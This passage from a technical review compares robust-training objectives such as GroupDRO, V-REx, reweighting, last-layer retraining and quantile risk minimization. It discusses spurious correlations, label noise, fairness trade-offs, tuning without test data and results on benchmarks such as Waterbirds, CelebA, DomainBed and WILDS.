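Their remedy is to discard majority-group examples until the groups are balanced, which worked where upweighting the minority failed. Counting memorised examples in Colored MNIST shows why the two methods differ. The table gives the share of the training set that a network would have to memorise if it relied on only one feature.

| Training set | Relying on colour | Relying on shape |
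|---|---|---|
| All images | 15% | 25% |
| All images, with the exceptions upweighted | 15% | 25% |
| Four groups (colour × label) cut to equal size | 50% | 25% |

Upweighting does not change how many images the network has to memorise. Removing images to balance the groups means that the network can memorise less by relying on shape, but it also discards 70% of the images. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions, while weighting the loss did not.

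Ordinary tuning may not reveal the problem. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for ERM between a model's dependence on a spurious feature and its test loss on data from the training distribution. Setting the ℓ2 penalty by ordinary validation loss may therefore produce a model that depends more on the spurious feature.

Qiao and Low add label noise to this account. In their linear model, a stable feature determines the true label, a spurious feature matches it for a share γ of the n examples, and noise then flips a share η of the labels. The model can use its many irrelevant features to memorise individual examples. A classifier that uses the stable feature has to memorise only the examples with flipped labels, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more examples.

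With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the stable feature requires no memorisation without noise, and the spurious feature requires 10 examples. With 25% noise the numbers are 250 and about 255, so the advantage of the stable feature has halved. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the spurious classifier has smaller parameters overall if

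‖w_stable‖² − ‖w_spurious‖² ≥ C n (1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

The left side measures how much larger the weights on the stable feature have to be, and C is the average amount of weight needed to memorise one example. More noise lowers the right side, which makes the condition easier to meet. More data raises it, and in the paper's simulations a larger training set did reduce the harm from noise.

### Can a strong penalty prevent memorisation?

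Zero risk in every environment is a minimum of the V-REx objective, but training may not reach it. Qiao and Low trained networks on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise for 20,000 steps, four times as long as in their main experiment. ERM and GroupDRO memorised the noisy labels, while V-REx and IRM with strong penalties largely avoided this. In the shorter runs, GroupDRO did clearly better than ERM and only slightly worse than the other two, so its performance depended heavily on the length of training.

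The proposed explanation relies on the negative weights that V-REx can give to environments. Memorising an image lowers the risk only in that image's environment. If that risk falls more than 1/(2λ) below the mean, V-REx reverses the environment's gradient and undoes some of the memorisation. At λ = 100, the threshold is 0.005. GroupDRO cannot reverse a gradient, although it can slow memorisation for a while by concentrating on the worst environment. The explanation is incomplete because memorisation that lowers the risk in every environment at the same rate would never make a weight negative.

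This result is compatible with Krueger and colleagues' finding. The variance penalty has little effect once a network has memorised its training data, but a strong penalty applied earlier can prevent memorisation. V-REx therefore need not fail in the same way as GroupDRO, at least on Colored MNIST.

Pretrained networks on real images did not show the same advantage. Qiao and Low treated the four groups of Waterbirds and of CelebA as environments and gave ERM the same group labels, so that it weighted the groups equally. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

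| Method | Waterbirds | With 10% label noise | CelebA | With 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, equal group weights | 86.7 | 61.4 | 88.1 | 63.1 |
| GroupDRO | 84.9 | 61.9 | 87.6 | 63.0 |
| V-REx | 87.4 | 59.2 | 89.3 | 60.2 |

Every method lost more than 20 points with label noise, and V-REx lost the most. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so have less time to memorise. They add that the spurious feature may not always be the easier one to learn, since gender may be harder to recognise in a photograph than blond hair. Their GroupDRO result on Waterbirds is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, so their search probably missed better settings.

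### Are the right features already there?

All these accounts assume that the network has learned the wrong thing, but it may have learned the stable features and given them too little weight in its last layer, which turns features into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a method based on this idea, deep feature reweighting, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The method trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally large.

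The Colored MNIST runs of Krueger and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. After a few epochs, the network relied on colour and had a test accuracy of about 15%. But its accuracy on greyscale digits kept improving, so it was still learning about shape.

Retraining the last layer also avoids several of the problems described above. If the balanced dataset contains new images, their losses are informative again because the network has not memorised them. Balancing removes the advantage of memorising a few exceptions. With the features frozen, the logistic loss is convex in the remaining parameters, so the convergence guarantee for GroupDRO applies to this step.

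But the title's claim that retraining is sufficient is too strong. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. A new last layer can only recombine existing features, so if one feature responds to both the bird and the water, no choice of weights in that layer will separate them.

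Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested an even simpler remedy. They balanced the classes or groups by discarding or reweighting examples, then trained as usual. This matched the best existing methods on common worst-group benchmarks. They also found that group labels matter most for choosing the final model. This may explain why reweighting worked despite the theory, since choosing by worst-group accuracy can select a model from a stage of training when the weights still have an effect.

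### Large pretrained models

In the theory of Zhai and colleagues, the starting point is one of the two things that determine the final model, and pretraining changes it. They therefore recommend pretraining on large datasets to improve robustness, along with collecting or generating more examples. But even with a better starting point, the example weights do not affect the final model in the limit. In a 2025 thesis on foundation models, Zhai still concludes that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

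In language-model pretraining, the losses normally stay well above zero, because many different words can follow a given passage and the model sees most of the text only a few times. Risk therefore still differs between kinds of text, and GroupDRO can act on those differences. Fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset is more likely to end with the model memorising the data and the losses vanishing.

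The number of passes through the fine-tuning data can then matter more than the objective. BERT users typically fine-tune for three or four epochs, but in one of Byrd and Lipton's experiments the effect of extreme class weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. On MultiNLI, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 77.7% after three epochs and 66.4% after 20, when it was close to ERM's.

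## What does each objective cost in average performance?

On MultiNLI, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. A drop in average accuracy can have three causes. Training may move weight away from the common groups, which dominate the average. The model may stop using a feature that is unstable but still predicts well in training. Or the objective may depend on a group with few examples, which makes its solution less precise.

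"Average" usually means that each group counts in proportion to its share of the training data, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Konti and colleagues, who study patients with different combinations of medical tests, point out that these shares reflect how often doctors ordered each combination, which may change. A method that lowers average accuracy on one mixture of groups may therefore raise it on another. In Konti and colleagues' census experiment, where education levels differed between training and testing, their extension of GroupDRO had both the highest average accuracy (0.715) and the highest worst-group accuracy.

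### Moving weight away from common groups

The fairest comparison comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned the regularization separately for each method. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Average: ERM | Upweighting | GroupDRO | Worst group: ERM | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
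| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The standard deviations of the averages are at most 0.3 points, so sampling error in the test sets does not explain the drops in average accuracy. On CelebA and MultiNLI, simple upweighting lowers average accuracy about as much as GroupDRO does and reaches a lower worst-group accuracy.

On Waterbirds, GroupDRO gains 28 points in worst-group accuracy but loses 3.5 points in average accuracy, which more than doubles the average error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%. It makes more errors overall because the common groups contain far more examples. Out of 1,000 images in the training proportions, about 12 show waterbirds on land. If this is the worst group for both models, GroupDRO makes about 3 fewer errors on those 12 images and 38 more on the rest. It has the higher overall accuracy only if waterbirds on land make up more than about 12% of the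 images, with the other groups in their usual proportions. For blond men in CelebA, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 5.5%.

Gaining the last few points of worst-group accuracy can lower average accuracy the most. On Waterbirds, ERM with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. GroupDRO with a strong ℓ2 penalty reached 96.6% and 84.6%, a gain of almost 25 points in worst-group accuracy for a loss of 0.7 in the average. Adding the adjustment for group size raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points but lowered the average by 2.9. On CelebA, however, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered the average by only 0.1.

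Recent results also suggest that much of the gain in worst-group accuracy can come with little loss in average performance. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method for guessing which Waterbirds images belong to the minority groups and giving those images more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one to two points. The method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, but this did little harm because extra weight on an image that the model already classifies correctly has little effect. These figures come from a single training run on one dataset.

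*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) covers Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Methods that balance the classes had nearly the same average accuracy as ERM, except when they discarded examples to do so, which left too little data. Retraining only the last layer also had little effect on average accuracy. Balancing classes is a milder change than balancing groups, so these results don't show that GroupDRO's losses in average accuracy were avoidable.

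### Giving up a predictive feature

A different part of the loss on Waterbirds comes from ignoring the background, which is useful for classifying most training images because it matches the bird in 95% of them. This effect is clearer on Colored MNIST. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, training accuracy fell from 87.4% with ERM to 71.5% with V-REx, while test accuracy rose from 17.1% to 68.7%, with settings tuned on the test environment. A network trained on greyscale digits had a training accuracy of 73.5%. Losing colour therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 16-point drop in training accuracy, and the other two may be due to the difficulty of optimising the V-REx objective.

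More data would not reduce this drop in average accuracy, because colour carries real information about the label in the training environments. Whether the drop is worth accepting depends on how often the relation between colour and label reverses. V-REx is more accurate overall than ERM if more than about 24% of future images come from the test environment and the rest resemble the training data. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, since ERM's training accuracy includes some memorised images. GroupDRO on the original environments avoids the drop by continuing to use colour, so it gives no protection when the relation reverses.

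### Relying on small groups

Replacing one of the 56 images of waterbirds on land can change that group's average loss by up to 1/56 of the loss's range, but the average over all 4,795 images by only up to 1/4,795. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) finds that the smallest groups limit GroupDRO's guarantees both in fitting the model and in choosing its settings on validation data.

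*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) gives the usual rate for worst-case criteria of this kind. The error in a group's estimated risk shrinks as 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of examples in that group, and the largest of these errors determines the guarantee. Halving the largest error on Waterbirds would take 168 more photographs of waterbirds on land, and extra photographs of landbirds on land would not help.

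Even equal group weights reduce the effective sample size. The four groups of Waterbirds have about 3,500, 1,060, 184 and 56 training images. If losses vary equally within each group, an equally weighted average over the groups is as noisy as a plain average of about 650 images. Cutting every group to 56 images leaves even fewer, 224 in total.

V-REx can need many more examples than equal weighting, even when the environments are equally large, because large weights of opposite sign amplify sampling noise. In the linear example with one cause and one effect, the V-REx solution at λ = 350 has weights of −3 and 4 on the two environments. If the weights are fixed and losses vary equally in both environments, the sampling variance of the weighted sum is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 25 for V-REx and 0.5 for equal weights. V-REx therefore needs 50 times as many examples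 to estimate its weighted sum equally well.

A small group may also be too narrow a sample of the cases it represents. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably in a test where the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds changed.

Small groups make evaluation less reliable too. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows that expected worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups grows, because one unusually hard group can lower it. The paper proposes averaging accuracy over the three worst groups instead, which is CVaR applied to evaluation. In its tests with many groups, choosing models by this average almost always led to fairer results.

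### Can an objective prefer a predictor that is worse everywhere?

One predictor *Pareto dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any environment and lower in at least one. Han and colleagues require any rule for combining group risks to give a worse score when a group's risk rises, so that a predictor can't improve its score by doing worse on a group.

If one predictor has a higher risk than another in every environment, it also has a higher GroupDRO and CVaR objective, because the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. But two predictors can tie when one is worse in only some environments. Risks of 0.2 and 0.5 have the same maximum as risks of 0.4 and 0.5, so GroupDRO may return either predictor. Han and colleagues prove that such ties cannot produce a dominated solution if the loss is strictly convex and the set of models is convex. In this example, a predictor halfway between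 the two would have a risk below 0.4 in the first environment and below 0.5 in the second, so the predictor with risks of 0.4 and 0.5 could not have been optimal. Neural networks do not meet this condition. A ranked average with steeply falling weights can also break such ties.

V-REx can rank a predictor above one that has lower risk in every training environment. In the linear example, the GroupDRO solution has training risks of 0.625 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.6875 and a variance of 0.0039, so its V-REx score is 0.6875 + 0.0039λ. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 in both environments, so it scores 1 for every λ. V-REx therefore ranks the causal predictor above the GroupDRO solution when λ exceeds 80.

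The solution that V-REx actually selects is dominated much earlier. It matches GroupDRO's at λ = 8, and at larger λ it gives the effect X₂ less weight than is best for either training environment. At λ = 80 its risks are about 0.74 and 0.79, both higher than GroupDRO's. Its mean risk cannot exceed that of the minimal equal-risk predictor, which is 1 here, compared with 0.67 for ERM.

### The levelling-down objection

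Fairness researchers call this behaviour *levelling down* and have criticised it. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term for achieving equality by making some groups worse off without helping the others. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can move some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Once further changes of this kind would cause too many false alarms, the developer can still close the remaining gap by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More of their cancers then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

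This happens because a requirement of equal rates leaves the rate itself open. Developers typically choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these, so the way to equalize rates with the least loss of accuracy is to raise the rate in one group and lower it in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues (2022) in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap while lowering the average rate of correctly detected cases in every group. Readers can't see such losses in reports that give only the gap between groups.

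The mean term in V-REx partly discourages equalizing risks by making performance worse in the environments where the model does well. A requirement that only asks for equal risks lacks this safeguard, but V-REx can still equalize risks this way when λ is large.

Krueger and colleagues reply that higher training risks can be necessary for good performance in new environments. In the linear example, this holds once the noise variance of X₂ exceeds 7. The argument does not apply when the training groups are the same people the system will serve, because the system will then never face a more extreme environment where accepting higher training risks would help. It also fails under unequal label noise, where V-REx raised the training risks and made the predictor less stable.

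Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for each group, such as a minimum share of cancers detected, instead of equal rates across groups. This is closer to GroupDRO than to V-REx. A ceiling t on every group's risk is achievable only if t is at least the GroupDRO optimum. If t is higher than that, the developer can choose the model with the lowest average risk among those that meet the ceiling.

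Avoiding dominated solutions does not guarantee that every group benefits. Han and colleagues predict workers' incomes in North Dakota from their age, which is about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. They measure each group's *relative improvement*, the fraction of the possible reduction in risk that a model achieves:

(R_g(f₀) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(f₀) − R_g*)

Here f₀ always predicts the mean income and R_g* is the group's lowest achievable risk. Minimising the worst excess risk achieves 82% of the possible risk reduction for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose risk would be lower under f₀. The two groups' excess risks are nearly equal, at 0.18 and 0.17 of the non-white group's possible reduction, but the white group's possible reduction is only about 0.1 in the same units.

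Maximising the lowest relative improvement gives both groups a 57% improvement, and no group can do worse than under f₀ as long as f₀ is one of the available models. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping by sex or race, and in 26% of them one group's possible reduction was more than twice the other's.

### Settings between the average and the worst case

CVaR over groups covers the range between the plain average and the full worst case, and V-REx also reaches solutions beyond GroupDRO's. Papers differ in how they state the CVaR level. This report uses 0.1 for the worst 10%, but *PERO* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted internet traffic, uses 0.9.

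*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* treats the choice of such a setting as a trade-off. Enlarging the set of possible test distributions traces out a frontier, along which one gives up some average performance to make the result less sensitive to a change in the distribution. One can calculate the frontier first and choose the setting afterwards. In the linear example, V-REx gives these points:

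| λ | Mean training risk | Difference between the two risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 8 (same as GroupDRO) | 0.688 | 0.125 |
| 350 | 0.830 | 0.020 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0 |

Going from ERM to λ = 8 removes almost half of the difference in risk between environments and raises the mean risk by only 0.02. Removing the last 0.02 of the difference raises the mean by 0.17. A moderate λ is therefore the better choice here, unless the application requires exact equality or the new environments may be extreme.

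### Quantile risk minimization

A drawback of λ is that its value has no direct meaning. Eastwood and colleagues designed quantile risk minimization to have a setting that does. They assume that training and test environments are independent draws from the same distribution of environments. For a chosen level α, the method looks for the predictor with the smallest t such that

Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α,

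where the probability is over the draw of a new environment e. With α = 0.9, the predictor should have a risk of at most t in nine out of ten new environments. A level of 0.5 minimises the median risk, and a level of 1 gives the worst case over all environments that have a positive probability of occurring. The quantile ignores how high the risk is in the remaining environments, whereas CVaR averages over them.

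The true distribution of risks is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it by placing a bell curve around each training risk and averaging the curves. The estimated distribution therefore extends beyond the largest training risk. As α approaches 1, the estimated quantile grows without limit unless the risks are equal. Training then favours predictors with equal risks, as V-REx does with a large λ.

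Fitting a single normal distribution instead gives Risk Variance Penalization, with κ = 1.28 for α = 0.9 and κ = 2.33 for α = 0.99. For α = 0.9, V-REx takes the same training step with a λ of about 13 when the standard deviation of the risks is 0.05, and about 128 when it is 0.005. No single λ therefore matches a given α throughout training.

How to interpret α depends on the assumption about how environments arise. Eastwood and colleagues suggest satisfying this assumption by design, for example by collecting data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying a model in all US hospitals. They also prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of environments and examples grow. With three or four training environments, the 90% quantile depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so α is only a rough measure of caution. Setting α = 0.9 also gives no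 guarantee for an environment unlike those in the sample, such as the reversed colours of Colored MNIST.

The best test of the method is iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table lists the mean, three quantiles and the maximum of the risk across the test cameras.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Highest |
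|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

GroupDRO had a higher mean risk than ERM and did not lower the highest risk. With 243 cameras, the largest training risk may come from a camera with few or unusual pictures, which makes it a poor predictor of the risk on the hardest new camera. The quantile method at α = 0.90 had the lowest mean risk, 0.98, so in this experiment it offered more protection without worsening average performance.

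That is better than the theory predicts, since ERM is the method that minimizes average training risk. Eastwood and colleagues note that 48 test cameras are a small sample and may be harder than the training cameras. The α levels also don't work quite as intended. Training at α = 0.90 and α = 0.99 gave the lowest risk at the matching quantile, but α = 0.90 also had a lower median risk than α = 0.50, and α = 0.25 did worse than ERM on every measure in the table.

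The trade-off is more ordinary on OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset for predicting the properties of molecules. It has 44,930 training environments and 43,793 test environments, which average fewer than four molecules each. ERM had the lowest mean risk, 0.051, but its highest risk was 16.0. The quantile method at α = 0.99 had a mean risk of 0.053 and a highest risk of 7.2. GroupDRO's mean risk was 0.21, about four times ERM's. The quantiles published for GroupDRO on this dataset repeat its iWildCam figures. They must be a mistake, because nonnegative risks with a median of 1.65 cannot have a mean of 0.21.

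## How do the two compare on benchmarks and in current models?

Most benchmarks have far fewer environments than the 243 training cameras of iWildCam. DomainBed, the standard test of accuracy in unseen environments, uses image collections with between three and six. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who introduced it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, wanted to compare methods under equal conditions, because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of tuning. Their procedure has four steps:

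1. Set one environment (a *domain*) aside for testing, and keep back 20% of the data in each of the others for tuning.
2. Train a model with each of 20 randomly drawn settings.
3. Choose one of the 20 models without using data from the test domain.
4. Measure its accuracy in the test domain. Then repeat the procedure with every other domain set aside, and average the results.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports a study that was run three times in full, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. No method improved on ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. The paper suggests that ERM may have done so well because it was trained with a larger network than most earlier papers used, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

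The first edition of DomainBed included GroupDRO but not V-REx. Eastwood and colleagues give accuracies for both on five of the datasets, in percent:

| Dataset | Domains | What differs between them | ERM | V-REx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 | Style of picture | 85.5 | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| VLCS | 4 | Source collection | 77.5 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| OfficeHome | 4 | Style of picture | 66.5 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
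| Terra Incognita | 4 | Camera location | 46.1 | 46.4 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | 6 | Style of picture | 40.9 | 33.6 | 33.3 |
| Published average | | | 63.3 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Average without DomainNet | | | 68.9 | 69.0 | 67.6 |

GroupDRO's five accuracies average 60.7, so the published 60.9 is probably an error. DomainNet accounts for all of V-REx's deficit and more than half of GroupDRO's. Krueger and colleagues lacked the computing power to include DomainNet in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. On the four datasets they used, V-REx was within one point of ERM.

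*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports accuracy on each of DomainNet's six domains. Both objectives score below ERM on all six, with the largest losses on clip art (47% against 63%) and paintings (34% to 36% against 50%). This may be because the domains differ greatly in difficulty. DomainNet has 345 classes, and its domains range from photographs to quick line drawings. Both objectives would then shift weight from the photographs to the drawings, even if the drawings are simply hard to tell apart. Tuning may also have contributed, since V-REx's average on DomainNet has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM.

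These gaps are less certain than they look. ERM's average on DomainNet is 44.0 in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* and 40.9 in the table above, while the averages for GroupDRO and V-REx are the same in both, so the 2025 comparison appears to combine a newer ERM result with old results for the other two. On Terra Incognita, GroupDRO scored 47.0 in the first edition of DomainBed and 43.2 in the later figures, a larger change than the gap between GroupDRO and ERM in either set of results.

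### Tuning without test data

Choosing settings is harder here than in ordinary machine learning, because no tuning data come from the test distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They compare three rules:

- *Pooled tuning* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from all the training domains together.
- *Leave-one-domain-out tuning* trains on all but one of the training domains, scores the model on the one left out, and averages over the choices.
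- *Test-domain tuning* picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test domain. It shows what a method could achieve, but is not a fair way to compare methods that are supposed to work without such data.

Average accuracies for two of the datasets were:

| Tuning rule | Colored MNIST: ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | Terra Incognita: ERM | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 52.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
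| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 46.2 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| Test-domain | 58.5 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 50.9 |

On Terra Incognita, switching from pooled to test-domain tuning raises ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points, while changing the objective makes a difference of less than three points under either tuning rule.

With pooled tuning, V-REx scores 52.1 on Colored MNIST, practically the same as ERM. Every method's mediocre average includes one complete failure. DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn for testing. When the test environment is one of the two where colour usually matches the label, the training data include the environment where the match is reversed. Colour is then unreliable in the pooled data, so even ERM learns shape and gets about 73% right in practice. When the reversed environment is held out, ERM learns colour and gets about 10% right, which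 brings its average over the three environments down to 52%.

V-REx can do much better in the reversed environment, reaching 68.7% accuracy when its settings are chosen using test data. Pooled tuning doesn't select those settings because its data come from the two environments where colour predicts the label better than shape does. A penalty strong enough to make the network drop colour lowers tuning accuracy by about ten points, so pooled tuning favours settings that let the network keep relying on colour, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

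Leave-one-domain-out tuning does not solve this problem. Setting aside the reversed environment leaves two training environments, so each tuning run has only one to train on. The variance of a single risk is zero whatever λ is, and GroupDRO with a single group is ERM. The tuning runs therefore cannot show how strong the penalty should be.

Another option is to tune on a different task where the right answer is known. Krueger and colleagues did this in a reinforcement learning experiment, in which an agent learns by trial and error to control a simulated robot. They added spurious features to the agent's observations, tuned the settings on a task called cartpole swing-up, and then trained on two other tasks, one with a walking figure and one with a finger that spins an object. Over ten runs on each, V-REx did better than both ERM and IRM. This is fairer evidence for V-REx than its best result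 on Colored MNIST, though all the tasks had the same kind of spurious feature.

Tuning on test data raises accuracy less when the same settings must serve several test domains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, using three domains of NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by surroundings. Tuning on the test domains raised accuracy by 1.3 points when each domain had its own settings, but by 0.7 points when all three shared them. The paper recommends testing every trained model on several new domains.

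### What each benchmark can distinguish

Colored MNIST can separate the two objectives because its builders made the relation between colour and label vary across environments, including the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the domains in DomainBed's other image collections change how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. A dog is labelled "dog" whether it is photographed or drawn, for example. V-REx therefore has no known spurious feature to reject. GroupDRO's guarantee does not apply either, because it covers only mixtures of the training domains, and sketches are not a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons.

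The small number of domains also limits these comparisons. With four domains, each model trains on three and is tested on the fourth, so V-REx has to estimate a predictor's stability from only three risks. Eastwood and colleagues add that four or six domains are too few to compare how methods do in their worst environments, which is where a worst-case objective ought to help. That leaves average accuracy as the only usable measure, and neither objective aims to maximise it.

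Test accuracy may also depend more on pretraining than on the training domains. Yu and colleagues compared retraining only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 with fine-tuning the whole network. Last-layer retraining relies more on the pretrained features and less on the new data. It was more accurate than fine-tuning on OfficeHome (67.9% against 65.5%) and only about a point less accurate on VLCS. Both collections contain many photographs like those in ImageNet, the labelled collection used for pretraining. On PACS, where three of the four domains are art, cartoons and sketches, fine-tuning was much more accurate (85.3% against 67.3%).

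When they replaced the pretrained network with one trained on unlabeled images, fine-tuning was better on OfficeHome too, by 57.3% to 43.4%. They therefore recommend using such networks to compare methods. A leaderboard based on ordinary pretraining partly measures how little a method disturbs features that were already good.

Qiao and Low tested the two objectives on environments that differ less sharply than those of Colored MNIST. They divided Waterbirds into two environments, each with half of the typical images. One received a third of the images with a misleading background and the other two thirds. The background is then misleading in about 3.4% of the images in one environment and 6.6% in the other. For a predictor that follows the background, the variance of the risks is 0.00026, about a tenth of what it is for colour in Colored MNIST. They divided CelebA in the same way. Worst-group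 accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | With 10% label noise | CelebA | With 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| GroupDRO | 82.6 | 65.6 | 71.9 | 61.7 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 |

V-REx leads in three of the four columns, most clearly on CelebA with noisy labels, but comes last on Waterbirds without noise. All the models were tuned on worst-group accuracy, which requires validation data with group labels. On four of the DomainBed datasets, with 10% or 25% of the training labels changed at random and the models tuned on test data, GroupDRO beat V-REx in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about a point. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, did better than both. Neither objective was consistently better than the other across these experiments.

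### Tests on known groups and on new environments

GroupDRO does much better on benchmarks that test the same groups it trained on. A recent comparison comes from Jeong, Kahng and Kim, who presented *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They used SubpopBench, which measures worst-group accuracy on eight datasets of images and text:

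| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Living17 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 66.8 | 50.2 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| CVaR over examples | 75.5 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 59.9 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 67.4 |
| Fixed group weights | 86.9 | 89.7 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 68.7 |
| Multi-expert GroupDRO | 83.8 | 90.4 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 32.6 | 69.5 |

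GroupDRO beats ERM by almost ten points, and about two thirds of that gain comes from CelebA and CheXpert. But fixed group weights, which need no worst-case objective, do slightly better on average. The exception is MultiNLI, where GroupDRO does better, as Sagawa and colleagues also found. The benchmark doesn't include V-REx, so it shows how useful group labels are but not which of the two objectives uses them better.

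The multi-expert method addresses a limitation of GroupDRO, which has to find one classifier for groups that may need different ones. It gives each of the m groups its own last layer, or *expert*, on top of shared features. Let R_ij be the risk of group i's expert on data from group j. Training minimises

Σ R_ii + γ · max over i and j of R_ij.

The sum keeps each expert good on its own group. The maximum covers all m² pairings of expert and group, so no expert may do very badly on another group's data. This matters because a new example's group is unknown at test time and the method averages the experts' outputs. Adding a small network to weight the experts raises the average in the table from 69.5 to 70.0.

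Jeong and colleagues tested whether the extra layers alone explain the improvement. GroupDRO with several separately initialised last layers averaged 67.8, only 0.4 points above ordinary GroupDRO, so most of the gain comes from the new objective. But that gain may not come from a stricter focus on the worst case. If all the experts were identical, the objective would be a weighted average of the mean and maximum risk. With four groups and γ = 0.5, which worked best in their tests on Waterbirds and CelebA, the mean would get 8/9 of the weight and the maximum 1/9. This is closer to training with equal group weights, which already does well on this benchmark, than to GroupDRO.

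The picture changes on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data come from new hospitals, cameras or countries. Jeong and colleagues compare their method with results from earlier papers:

| Method | Camelyon17 (tissue images), accuracy | iWildCam (animals), F1 score | PovertyMap (satellite images), worst-group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8, or 84.2 with pretraining | 31.0 | 0.45 |
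| GroupDRO | 68.4 | 23.9 | 0.39 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | – | – |
| Multi-expert GroupDRO | 87.8 | 31.5 | 0.49 |

GroupDRO performs worse than ERM on all three datasets, even on PovertyMap's worst-group measure. This is the same contrast as before between mixtures of known groups and environments outside them.

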